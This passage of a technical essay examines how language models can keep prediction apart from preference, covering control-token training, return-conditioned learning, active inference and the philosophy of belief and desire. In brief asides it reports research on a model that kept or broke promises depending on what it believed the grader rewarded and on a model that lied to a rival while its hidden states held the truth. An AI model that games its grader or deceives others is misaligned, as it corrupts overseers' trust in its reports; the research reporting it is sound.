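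*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) uses a related comparison to measure beliefs. It scores six possible replies by their average log-probability per token, treats the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice, and measures how much more often the model chooses the reply that fits a belief after training than before. Comparing before and after removes fixed differences between the replies, but a model that had only learned to prefer a certain kind of reaction could show the same shift as one that had adopted the belief. The paper also tests the model on situations unlike those in training, which makes a simple preference for familiar wording a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a broader preference.

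**Asking for probabilities.** When a model states a probability for each option, the result no longer depends directly on how common the option's wording is. Wagner and Abend prefer stated probabilities for a similar reason. But tuning can also favour certain numbers, as it did when reward models gave higher scores to high confidence regardless of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that stated confidence depends both on how uncertain the model is and on how accurately it expresses that uncertainty. They found no calibration results in public reports on recent models from nine families, so anyone who wants to rely on a model's stated probabilities will usually have to test them first.

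## Training on labelled outcomes to keep prediction and preference separate

Reward-based tuning changes a model's text probabilities to reflect a preference, so a tuned model can give a true answer a low probability because of its tone. Developers can avoid this by labelling each text, or each sequence of actions, with its score and training the model with the ordinary prediction objective. The model learns which texts go with which scores, and developers apply a preference only when they use the model, by asking for a high score.

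### Recovering a credence from labelled data

Suppose again that A is the correct answer 60% of the time and B 40%. The training texts answer A 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and a grader has labelled each text "correct" or "wrong". As in the earlier example of conditioning on success, 52% of the texts are correct, and 69.2% of those answer A. A perfect predictor therefore gives A a probability of 0.692 after the label "correct". Bayes' rule turns this back into the chance that A is correct:

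$$P(\text{correct}\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid\text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})}{P(A)}=\frac{0.692\times0.52}{0.6}=0.6$$

All three numbers are available from the model. If each text starts with its label, the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.52. Half of the texts labelled wrong contain answer A, so the model's unconditional probability of A, averaged over the two labels, is $0.52\times0.692+0.48\times0.5=0.6$. If the label comes after the answer instead, we can read the probability of "correct" given A directly from the model, and it is 0.6. The method doesn't involve $\beta$. B still has a probability of 0.31 under the label "correct", which is easy to measure, but it could be too rare to measure easily in a reward-tuned policy with a weak penalty.

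The disadvantage is lower accuracy. Answers sampled under the label "correct" are right 53.8% of the time, compared with 52% in the data and 60% for a policy that always answers A. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, but may barely raise it. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and past agents chose them equally often, conditioning closes only 1% of the gap in success rate between those agents and the best policy.

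A user can ask for more by exaggerating the effect of the label:

$$\pi_w(y)\propto P(y)\left(\frac{P(y\mid\text{correct})}{P(y)}\right)^{w}$$

In the example, A has its original probability of 0.6 when $w=0$, 0.692 when $w=1$, and 0.92 when $w=5$. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that policies of this kind do at least as well as the original if better actions are more likely to receive the label. In their tests on goal-reaching tasks, a larger $w$ sometimes gave twice the success rate of ordinary conditioning. The weight $w$ has much the same role as $1/\beta$ in reward-based tuning, but the user sets it after training, so adjusting it doesn't change the model's predictions.

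### From reward commands to control tokens

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving an agent its reward as an input instead of having it predict the reward. The agent learns from past experience which actions followed which results, and a user can then command it to get a lot of reward within a certain time. Decision Transformer (2021) applied the same idea with the kind of network that language models use. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its input is a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go", meaning the total reward still to come. The model learns to predict the next action with an ordinary prediction loss, and doesn't estimate values with the Bellman equations. The network may matter less than the label, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a much smaller, simpler network that matched Decision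 Transformer on most of a set of simulated movement tasks when it received the same kind of label.

Language models can take labels as control tokens, which are special tokens placed in the text. The language model CTRL (2019) uses codes for a text's source, such as a web address or a section of Reddit. Quark (2022) sorts a model's own outputs into groups by reward and trains the model with a token for each group. SteerLM (2023) labels responses with several attributes, such as helpfulness and humour, which the user can set separately.

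*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, another paper led by Korbak, used control tokens from the start of pretraining. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" token before it if the score passed a threshold and a "bad" token if it didn't. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Text generated after the "good" token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. Discarding low-scoring documents also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than control tokens did on two of three tasks, because the model wasn't trained on the discarded text.

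A model trained with labels throughout pretraining produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for a model that received feedback only in the second half of training and 0.0023 for one that received it only in about the last tenth. The early labels also made the model harder to attack, although attackers were still finding more effective prompts after ten rounds. On a programming benchmark, the labelled model did worse than one trained in the ordinary way. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because their results with it weren't competitive, so the comparison is not evidence that labels beat RLHF. They measured unwanted text and general ability, but did not test whether Bayes' rule would recover accurate probabilities from the labels.

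Later work has changed what the label contains and how it reaches the model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token throughout unsafe text, then steers generation away from continuations that make the token likely. This steering uses the probability of the label given the text, the quantity that Bayes' rule recovers. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses written criticism as the label. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained to follow criticism may follow it even when it is wrong.

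Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the label out of the text in *Steerable by Design*. They point out that a model without a label has to infer from the context what kind of text it is reading, so whoever writes the context controls that inference. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model continue as if the whole document came from Reddit. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives labels for 844 groups of features through a separate network, which the text can influence only indirectly because the main network reads from it but can't write to it. Mancelle-3B was about as steerable as a similar-sized Qwen model and much more resistant to adversarial inputs.

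*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. A separate value network estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task. During training, the robot model receives the text "Advantage: positive" if an action improves on that estimate by more than a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The label is sometimes left out so that the same network learns the probabilities of actions both with and without it. On the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Those gains also reflect new practice data and human corrections, but conditioning on the label did better than a version of PPO trained on the same robot data. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a model to predict the positive or negative label directly instead of applying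 a threshold to a score.

When a value network supplies the labels, Bayes' rule recovers the probability that the network would label an action as good, not the probability that the action will succeed. Any mistakes in the value network carry over into the result.

### Lucky successes and scores beyond the data

A high return in the data may have been luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe an agent with three actions, which past agents chose equally often. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 or −6 with equal probability, an average of −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but never returns exactly 1. A model trained on this data and asked for a return of 1 chooses the second action a third of the time, because that action produced a third of the past returns of 1. The model's average return is therefore $\frac23\times1-\frac13\times2.5\approx-0.17$,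 however much data it is trained on.

The model's predictions are still accurate in this example. Half of all past attempts returned 1, so Bayes' rule correctly gives the second action a probability of $\frac{1/3\times1/2}{1/3}=0.5$ of returning 1. The mistake is to use the conditioned probabilities as a policy. A user who recovered the probability of every return could calculate each action's average return and choose the safe one.

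Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome wouldn't change the predictions of how the environment responds. Their repair, ESPER, groups past attempts so that the group says nothing about the environment's luck, then labels each attempt with its group's average return. The table shows the best average scores on three tasks with random outcomes, where 1 is the maximum:

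| Task | Labels with actual returns | ESPER | Value-based method (CQL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Only the second ever gives 1, so a model asked for a reward of 1 always chooses it and gets 0.1 on average. Russo's analysis suggests instead labelling each attempt a success at random, with probability equal to its reward. If past agents chose both actions equally often, a model trained on these labels and asked for a success chooses the first action 90% of the time.

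Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the average return can fall short of the requested one:

$$\text{shortfall}\leq\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest chance that the environment departs from its usual response to an action, $\alpha$ is the share of the data that reached the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps. The bound also requires the user to subtract each reward from the requested return as it arrives. When the environment is fully predictable, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the model achieves any return that appears in the data. Text generation is predictable in this sense, but a noisy grader can still reward a bad answer by luck.

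The term $1/\alpha$ becomes infinite if no past attempt reached the requested score. The data then don't determine the conditional probabilities, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Rare scores also cause trouble. In one fully predictable example, learning to prefer the better first action takes about $10^{H/2}$ past attempts for a task of $H$ steps, or ten billion when $H = 20$. A method based on the Bellman equations needs far fewer because it can combine the good beginning of one attempt with the good ending of another, which conditioning on whole returns generally can't do.

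If a label has only two values, such as "good" and "bad", a user can't ask for a score that no example in the data reached. But the user can then ask only for typical good text, even if a few examples were much better.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

Bayes' rule recovered the right credence in the example with A and B because the writers' choices didn't depend on which answer was correct. Suppose instead that the writers always know the answer. They write A 60% of the time, because A is correct that often, and every text has the label "correct". Bayes' rule now gives $0.6\times1/0.6=1$ for A, and also 1 for B. These values correctly predict that a writer who gives either answer will be right, but they can't both be the model's credences about the answer.

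*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a model when it acts. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the model opens a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, because every box the expert opened contained one. The correct probability is one half. The model makes this error, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion, because it treats its own action as evidence about something that only the expert knew.

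Feedback from the environment may not correct the error. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model picks machine 3, it treats the choice as the expert's, which multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6. If the machine then doesn't pay, the odds fall only by a factor of 3, so they are still twice what they were before the pick. In two of three sample runs, the model mostly settled on a wrong machine.

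*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Statements like this in text usually come from someone who knew, so once the guess is part of the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Choosing a label can have the same effect. Ortega and colleagues point out that setting a goal is an action, so conditioning on it gives the model false information. If a user puts "correct" in front of a question that nobody can answer, the label implies that the author knew the answer. A separate channel like the one in Mancelle-3B keeps the text from interfering with the label, but it doesn't make the label true.

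The correct calculation treats the model's own past actions as interventions, which means updating on their results but not on the fact that the model chose them. To train a model to do this, Ortega and colleagues let it act, ask an expert which action the expert would have taken in the same situation, and train the model to predict that answer. This method requires an expert during training. Ortega and colleagues regard learning the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

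Another fix is to train the model on its own attempts, labelled with what happened. The model's guesses can't depend on facts it never had, so its data resemble the first example with A and B, where Bayes' rule worked. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. The experts in the training data knew the full code, but the model could learn only ten of its positions, because the other five changed from game to game. Training the model on its own games reduced a measure of its delusion about whether the lock would open from 1.39 to 0.18. It found the code about as often as before (16.3% before and 17.1% after), so the training mainly corrected its predictions.

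### Whether the deployed model is still a predictor

Once someone fixes the label, the model's output is a policy. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes a Decision Transformer as a family of policies, one for each requested return. Like a reward-tuned probability, the 0.692 that the model gives to A under the label "correct" is not a credence. Training with labels also lets the same network answer under the label "wrong" or predict the label itself. If a company always inserts "correct" and hides the other outputs, its users can't recover the 0.6.

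The label also has to stay in the training data. Developers commonly keep only the successful answers and fine-tune a model on them without the label. The fine-tuned model gives A the same 0.692, but the preference is now in its parameters. Recovering the credence requires the original model and its success rate.

Repeating this step turns it into reward maximisation. Russo shows that if the developer collects new answers after every small update, conditioning on success is the same as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, apart from the step size. In the example, each full round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, so after ten rounds A has a probability of 0.99.

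Repeated retraining can also correct an error that remains after one round of training. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players who win, only a third started with a diamond, because most who did so later chose a heart and lost. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although it would never make that later mistake itself. Retraining the model repeatedly on its own wins raises this share to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths.

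Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the first policy gives every action some probability. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) extends such results to a broad class of problems and calculates how many rounds are needed. However, *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) describes a variant that can fail to converge when outcomes are random. Training on a model's own attempts removes false evidence from the predictions, but if the developer keeps only the successes, it also makes the alternatives too rare to measure. Keeping the failures, with their labels, avoids this problem.

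A developer might also apply ordinary reward-based tuning to a model already trained on labels. If the developer tunes the model under the label "correct", with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy raises the probability of A from 0.692 to 0.770. Bayes' rule with the old success rate and the old unconditional probability then gives A a 67% chance of being correct instead of 60%, and the figures for A and B no longer sum to 1. The model's outputs under other labels might stay the same, but the theory doesn't guarantee this because they use the same parameters. A researcher could check by comparing the model's predictions of the label before and after tuning.

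Saving a copy of the model from before the tuning is safer. A developer can then deploy the tuned model and use the old one for predictions, though the old one won't include anything the tuned model has since learned. Amin and colleagues also keep the pretrained version of their robot model, but they use it to help prevent drift, by retraining from it in each round of practice instead of continuing from the last round.

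## Goals written as prior beliefs in active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, seems to combine prediction and preference, which training on labels keeps separate. It represents an agent's goals as prior beliefs about what the agent will observe, and the agent acts to make those beliefs come true. Critics object that this confuses belief with desire. They could raise a similar objection to a tuned language model, because its probabilities also express preferences.

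### Acting to fulfil a prediction

In active inference, an agent has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to hidden states of the world and to the observations they cause. The surprise of an observation is its negative log-probability. Agents usually can't compute surprise exactly, so they minimise an upper bound on it, the variational free energy. When an observation doesn't match a prediction, an agent can revise the prediction or change the world. For example, someone who predicts a body temperature of 37°C and feels cold may put on a coat.

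Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum's *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* distinguishes two versions of the theory. In the "optimistic" version, the agent predicts favourable observations and resists revising these predictions, so it has to act to make them true. In the "preference" version, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy.

### Expected free energy

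*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) defines the expected free energy of a plan $\pi$, here a sequence of actions, in a form that simplifies to

$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\Big]}_{\text{information gain}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log p_C(o)\big]}_{\text{utility}}$$

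Here $q$ is the agent's forecast of the hidden states $s$ and observations $o$, and $p_C$ is its preferred distribution over observations. Information gain measures how much the observations would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden states. Utility is high when the plan leads to observations that are probable under $p_C$. The agent favours plans with a low $G$.

Suppose an agent in a cold room has a preferred distribution of 0.9 for feeling warm and 0.1 for feeling cold. It can stay, or go to one of two other rooms. One has a heater that the agent knows works at random half the time. The other has an untested heater that either always works or never does, with equal probability. With no other reason to favour any plan, the agent chooses each one with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$:

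| Plan | Information gain | Utility | $G$ | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the cold room | 0 | −2.30 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| Go to the unreliable heater | 0 | −1.20 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Go to the untested heater | 0.69 | −1.20 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Both heaters offer the same chance of warmth, but the agent prefers the untested one because a visit would settle whether it works.

*Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) computes the preferred probabilities as a softmax of separate scores, $C$. In the example, the score for warmth must be 2.20 higher than the score for cold, because $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$. The normalising constant is the same for every plan, so ranking plans by the second term gives the same order as ranking them by the expected value of $C$, and the "prior belief" therefore serves as a utility function.

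### The dark room

An agent that only minimises prediction error could sit in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens. Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger wouldn't solve this problem, because hunger in such a room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". In a separate note, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) attributes the difficulty to the theory's small set of concepts, which doesn't include desires, drives or reward signals.

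Defenders had already replied that surprise depends on the agent's model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, most agents would be highly surprised to be shut in a dark room, because evolution and learning have given them other expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to be in one. In the heater example, an agent that expects warmth with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 2.30 whenever it feels cold, even if the cold never changes.

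Sun and Firestone accept that this gets the agent out of the room, but they worry that it could explain any behaviour. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. The implicit reward has the same weakness, since every policy is optimal for some reward. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that the theory makes specific predictions once a researcher has set an organism's initial expectations based on what it needs to survive. This answers the worry only if the researcher can specify those expectations without looking at the behaviour they are meant to explain.

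Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, also object that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what the agent wants, so explaining behaviour by optimistic predictions brings desires back in. Pessimistic predictions are a further problem. A mechanism that fulfils predictions should make someone who expects to drink too much drink more, but that person may instead ask friends to stop them.

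Another reply relies on the information term. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent minimising free energy over the long term has to explore, and that this curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics. But *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), by three of the same researchers, shows that a more direct extension of free energy into the future lacks the information term. Expected free energy is this extension minus the information gain, so the curiosity comes from how expected free energy is defined. Curiosity also explains only some behaviour. Sun and Firestone mention people who reread a favourite poem, from which they have little left to learn.

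### Believing it is cold while expecting warmth

A more basic problem is that the agent in the cold room seems to believe something false if it expects to be warm. But if it knows that it is cold, its "belief" that it will be warm looks like a desire. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept in a sense that the agent's belief is false, since they think agents need optimistic expectations. They also write that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

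On the active inference account, a prediction acts as a goal because of its precision, the weight it gets relative to the evidence. Yon, Heyes and Press object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that this weighting is zero-sum. Suppose the agent predicts 22°C, its senses indicate 12°C, and its estimate is a weighted average of the two. With a weight of 0.9 on the prediction, the estimate is 21°C, so the agent hardly notices the cold it is supposed to escape. With a weight of 0.1, the estimate is a fairly accurate 13°C, but the prediction has little power to drive action.

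Yon and colleagues cite evidence that people can hold a goal and a conflicting belief at the same time. When something disturbs a reaching movement, people notice and correct it before the movement ends. Some people with addictions strongly want a drug that they expect not to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel an urge to perform actions they believe have no effect. These cases count against the idea that a single prediction serves as both goal and belief, but Yon and colleagues acknowledge that some levels of the brain may still not distinguish the two. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same objection about speech.

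Klein's criticism, as Junker and colleagues summarise it, concerns learning. A prediction such as "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to resist evidence, or a thirsty agent could conclude that it doesn't drink. But the agent must also abandon the prediction when it learns that the water is contaminated. Writing every exception into the prediction would make it impossibly complex. An agent with separate desires can stop wanting that water without changing its other beliefs.

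Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that precision is flexible. In a hunger striker, a social expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily one. They also describe a child who aims to be a maths whiz, discovers that she isn't very good at it, and revises her expectation. These cases show how one state could change roles over time, but not how it could play both roles at once.

### Keeping preferences in a separate term

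Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue that the charge confuses two kinds of model. Models of motor control may not need desires, but models of decision-making contain terms that correspond to what an agent desires and how strongly, even though those terms aren't labelled as desires in the mathematics. They illustrate this with simulations of an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons.

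Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the structure of the standard models. Matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, matrix B gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a separate matrix, C, contains the preferred observations. An agent that prefers red but finds only blue can therefore learn that its environment is blue without changing C. The agent in the heater example likewise has no false belief about the room. It predicts warmth with a probability of 0 if it stays, although its preferred distribution gives warmth a probability of 0.9.

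A 2022 book by Parr and colleagues, who are proponents of active inference, describes expected free energy as replacing value with prior belief. Junker and colleagues quote this description and respond that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution. They classify the preferred distribution as a desire because it guides the choice of plans and can stay fixed while beliefs about the environment change.

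Whether preferences stay distinct from beliefs depends on how the agent learns. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model by Sajid and others in which agents update their preferences by counting what they observe. In an environment with more obstacles than goals, these agents learn to seek out obstacles. Suppose the preferred distribution in the heater example starts with nine counts of warmth and one of cold. After 90 more observations of cold, it gives cold a probability of 0.91. So even preferences stored separately from beliefs converge with them if both are learned from the same evidence by the same rule. The "endogenous reward" of a base model has the same defect, since it ranks answers by how likely the training text makes them.

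Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. He treats desire as an inference, shaped by feeling, about how much confidence to place in possible actions. He reserves the word "desire" for conscious, deliberate motivation, since habits can reach a goal without it. His account explains desire differently, but it still includes preferred states, which critics identify with desire.

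### A prior over outcomes or a likelihood of success

Control as inference and active inference both turn goals into probabilities. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) sets out the two approaches in the same notation. Control as inference leaves the model of the world unchanged and adds the optimality variable, whose probability is the exponential of the reward. Active inference builds goals into the model itself by biasing the prior over observations towards rewarding ones, so it needs no extra variable.

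Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference keeps an accurate model strictly separate from the agent's goals, whereas active inference "contaminates" the model with value. The apparent conflict with Junker and colleagues' view arises because the two groups are describing different parts of the calculation. The biased distribution $\tilde p(o)$ replaces the forecast inside the logarithm, but the agent still averages over an unbiased forecast $q(o\mid\pi)$, which it needs to tell which plan leads to warmth.

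The two approaches also explore differently. Suppose the agent with the heaters has no preference between warm and cold. Under active inference, it goes to the untested heater 50% of the time, goes to the unreliable one 25% of the time, and stays where it is 25% of the time. Millidge and colleagues' version of control as inference doesn't reward information but penalises states that produce unpredictable observations. Under this version, the agent stays 40% of the time, goes to the untested heater 40% of the time, and goes to the unreliable one 20% of the time.

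Millidge and colleagues show that the objectives of active inference and control as inference can match when the agent observes the state directly and active inference puts the bias in the likelihood instead of the prior. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from optimal control, and *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classifies active inference as a form of control as inference. The boundary between the two frameworks therefore depends partly on which objective a researcher chooses.

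### One set of probabilities in a tuned model

Millidge and colleagues compare agents that model an environment, not tuned language models. The formulas nevertheless suggest how their comparison would apply.

Both control as inference and active inference can describe the optimal tuned policy. In the example with answers A and B, control as inference gets probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083 by conditioning the reference model on success. Active inference could take the same two numbers as the preferred distribution over answers, because the tuning objective penalises the model's divergence from them. Expected free energy contains a similar divergence, called risk, between expected and preferred observations. The tuned probabilities are the same either way, so we can't use them to tell whether the value entered through conditioning on success or through the preferred distribution.

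However, the standard tuning objective has no term for information gain. It encourages a model to ask a clarifying question only if the grader rewards the question itself or a better answer that follows from it.

The agent in the cold room has two numbers for warmth, a forecast of 0 and a preference of 0.9, while a tuned model outputs only one number for answer A, 0.917. In this respect the model resembles the optimistic version of active inference, where one prediction serves as both belief and goal.

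Unlike the optimistic agent's prediction, which is false for as long as the room stays cold, a tuned model's 0.917 is automatically correct as a prediction of its own behaviour, because the software samples the answer from that distribution. Belief and goal conflict only when a reader takes 0.917 as the probability that A is true.

Junker and colleagues' criteria apply to the whole agent, so a tuned network could still have separate preferences inside it. Højmark and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this. New beliefs about the grader changed the model's choices in the way we would expect if it had a stable preference for pleasing the grader, which suggests that the network can learn new facts while its goal stays the same. However, the experiment doesn't show that the network stores its goal in a separate place like the matrix C.

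## Whether one state can be both a belief and a desire

In the active inference dispute, one side treats a single prediction as both a belief and a goal, and the other side holds that these are two separate states. Philosophers frame the same question as one about direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire moves a person to change the world. A fine-tuned model's probability seems to have both directions of fit, since evidence about the answer can change it and it also determines what the model writes. It could be one state with two roles, or the joint result of a belief and a desire.

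### Shopping lists and food calls

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, introduces direction of fit with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory. Only the way the list is used determines which it is. Likewise, being a probability doesn't make a model's output a belief.

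In 1987, Michael Smith restated the metaphor of direction of fit as a claim about dispositions. On his account, a person's belief that the door is shut tends to disappear when they see that it is open, while a desire for the door to be shut tends to persist and disposes them to shut it. Critics such as David Sobel and David Copp object that some beliefs survive contrary evidence and some desires don't survive disappointment. For example, a fan may stop caring about a match once their team falls behind. The account also explains direction of fit in terms of perception, which already has the direction of fit of a belief.

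Robert Stalnaker defines desire partly in terms of belief, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies his definition to AI agents. On this definition, someone who desires an outcome tends to do whatever would produce it if their beliefs were correct, so an observer can't identify a desire from behaviour without assuming something about the agent's beliefs. The same problem arose in separating belief from preference in a tuned policy.

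J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" for a single state with both directions of fit. A possible example is the conviction that one must help a stranger, if it both represents helping as right and moves the person to help. One objection to besires applies only if the belief and the desire have the same content. The objection is that seeing the door open should remove a belief that it is shut but not a desire for it to be shut, so one state can't be both. In the example of the stranger, the belief is that helping is right and the desire is to help, so seeing that nobody is helping gives no reason to abandon either.

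Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu" representations also have two contents. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to eat. The call describes a fact (there is food here) and directs an action (come and eat). Millikan argues that it is not simply a description plus an instruction, because it leads directly to the action, without the chick forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat to infer what to do. An animal must be more sophisticated to have separate beliefs and desires, because it has to be able to combine them. Millikan suggests that human intentions may also be pushmi-pullyu representations, because they direct what people do and describe their future, which lets them plan around it.

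Millikan holds that a representation's content depends on its function, which is roughly the effect that explains why things of its kind continue to exist. Reward-based training is loosely similar, because it strengthens the computations that led to rewarded answers. In RLVR, a high probability of answer A causes the model to write A, which earns a reward only if A is correct. So the probability resembles the hen's call, with "write A" as the instruction and "A is correct" as the description. If a grader instead rewards agreement with the user, the description becomes "the user thinks A".

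However, this classification may not tell us much. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if theories like Millikan's count simple representations as pushmi-pullyu, they have to count all representations that way.

*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) sets a stricter standard for directive representations. They have to help bring about an outcome in a way that doesn't depend on any particular behaviour. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a "trigger", because it reliably produces one behaviour. By this standard, a next-token probability looks like a trigger too, since it only makes the software write that token more often. A preference for the grader's approval could qualify as directive, because in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late checkpoint of o3 tended to keep or break a promise depending on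 which it believed the grader rewarded. So if a tuned model has anything like a desire, it is probably earlier in the computation than the output probabilities.

### What moves a tuned probability

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a version of the dispositional test that researchers could apply to a network. A belief is a part of the model's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does.

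The formula for the optimal policy predicts how a tuned probability would do on this test. Suppose new evidence in the prompt raises the chance that A is correct from 60% to 90%, and the reference model's probability of A rises by the same amount. The table shows the tuned probability of A before and after the evidence, with two possible answers and $\beta=0.2$:

| What earns a reward of 1 | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
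|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Answer A, whether or not it is correct | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| The correct answer | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| The wrong answer | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Without a reward, the probability responds only to evidence, as a belief would. When A always earns the reward, evidence hardly changes the probability, which looks like a desire to say A. The evidence still raises the log-odds by 1.79, the same amount as without a reward, but an observer who looked only at the probabilities would miss this effect.

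In the last row, which is the most informative, evidence that A is correct makes the model less likely to answer A. Such evidence couldn't weaken a belief that A is correct. It could change a choice, though, since a person paid for wrong answers would also avoid A after learning that it was probably right. A probability that moves with both evidence and reward therefore behaves like a choice that results from a belief and a desire, and we don't need a besire to explain it.

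Desires can also respond to evidence. Someone who wants an umbrella only to stay dry will stop wanting it after learning that it will not rain. So a state that responds to evidence is not necessarily a belief. *Language Models as Agent Models* avoids this problem by requiring desires to be independent of observations, but its definition therefore covers only what an agent ultimately wants.

Better evidence for a besire would be a state inside the network that always played both roles, so that any change in what it represented also changed what it made the model do. Jayabahu's lying model is a counterexample, at least for one simple fact, because a probe could recover the true bit from its hidden states while the model was giving a rival the false one.

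### A credence that the answer is good

Another proposal is that a tuned probability is a belief that the answer is good. Such a belief might explain why the model gives the answer, with no need for a separate desire.

The simplest objection is that the probabilities of different answers have to sum to 1, but credences in their goodness don't. If a user asks for a poem and the model could write any of ten equally likely poems, all certainly good, each poem has a probability of 0.1, even though the credence that it is good is 1.

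An observer can still recover differences between such credences by comparing answers. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability, the first two are certainly good, and the third has a 50% chance of being good. With a reward of 1 for a good answer and $\beta=0.5$, the tuned probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The log-ratios of the first and third answers differ by 1, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5, the correct difference in credence, although none of the tuned probabilities is itself a credence in goodness. The same calculation recovers probabilities of correctness after RLVR, where the overall level was fixed because exactly one answer was correct. Since any number of answers may be good in this example, the observer can't determine the level without already knowing the credence for one of them.

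A model can avoid this restriction by predicting a label. If it reads a finished poem and predicts whether a grader will mark it "good", it can give a probability near 1 for all ten poems. That probability is a better candidate for a credence that the poem is good than the probability of writing the poem, but the software doesn't sample the poem from it.

### Lewis's theorem

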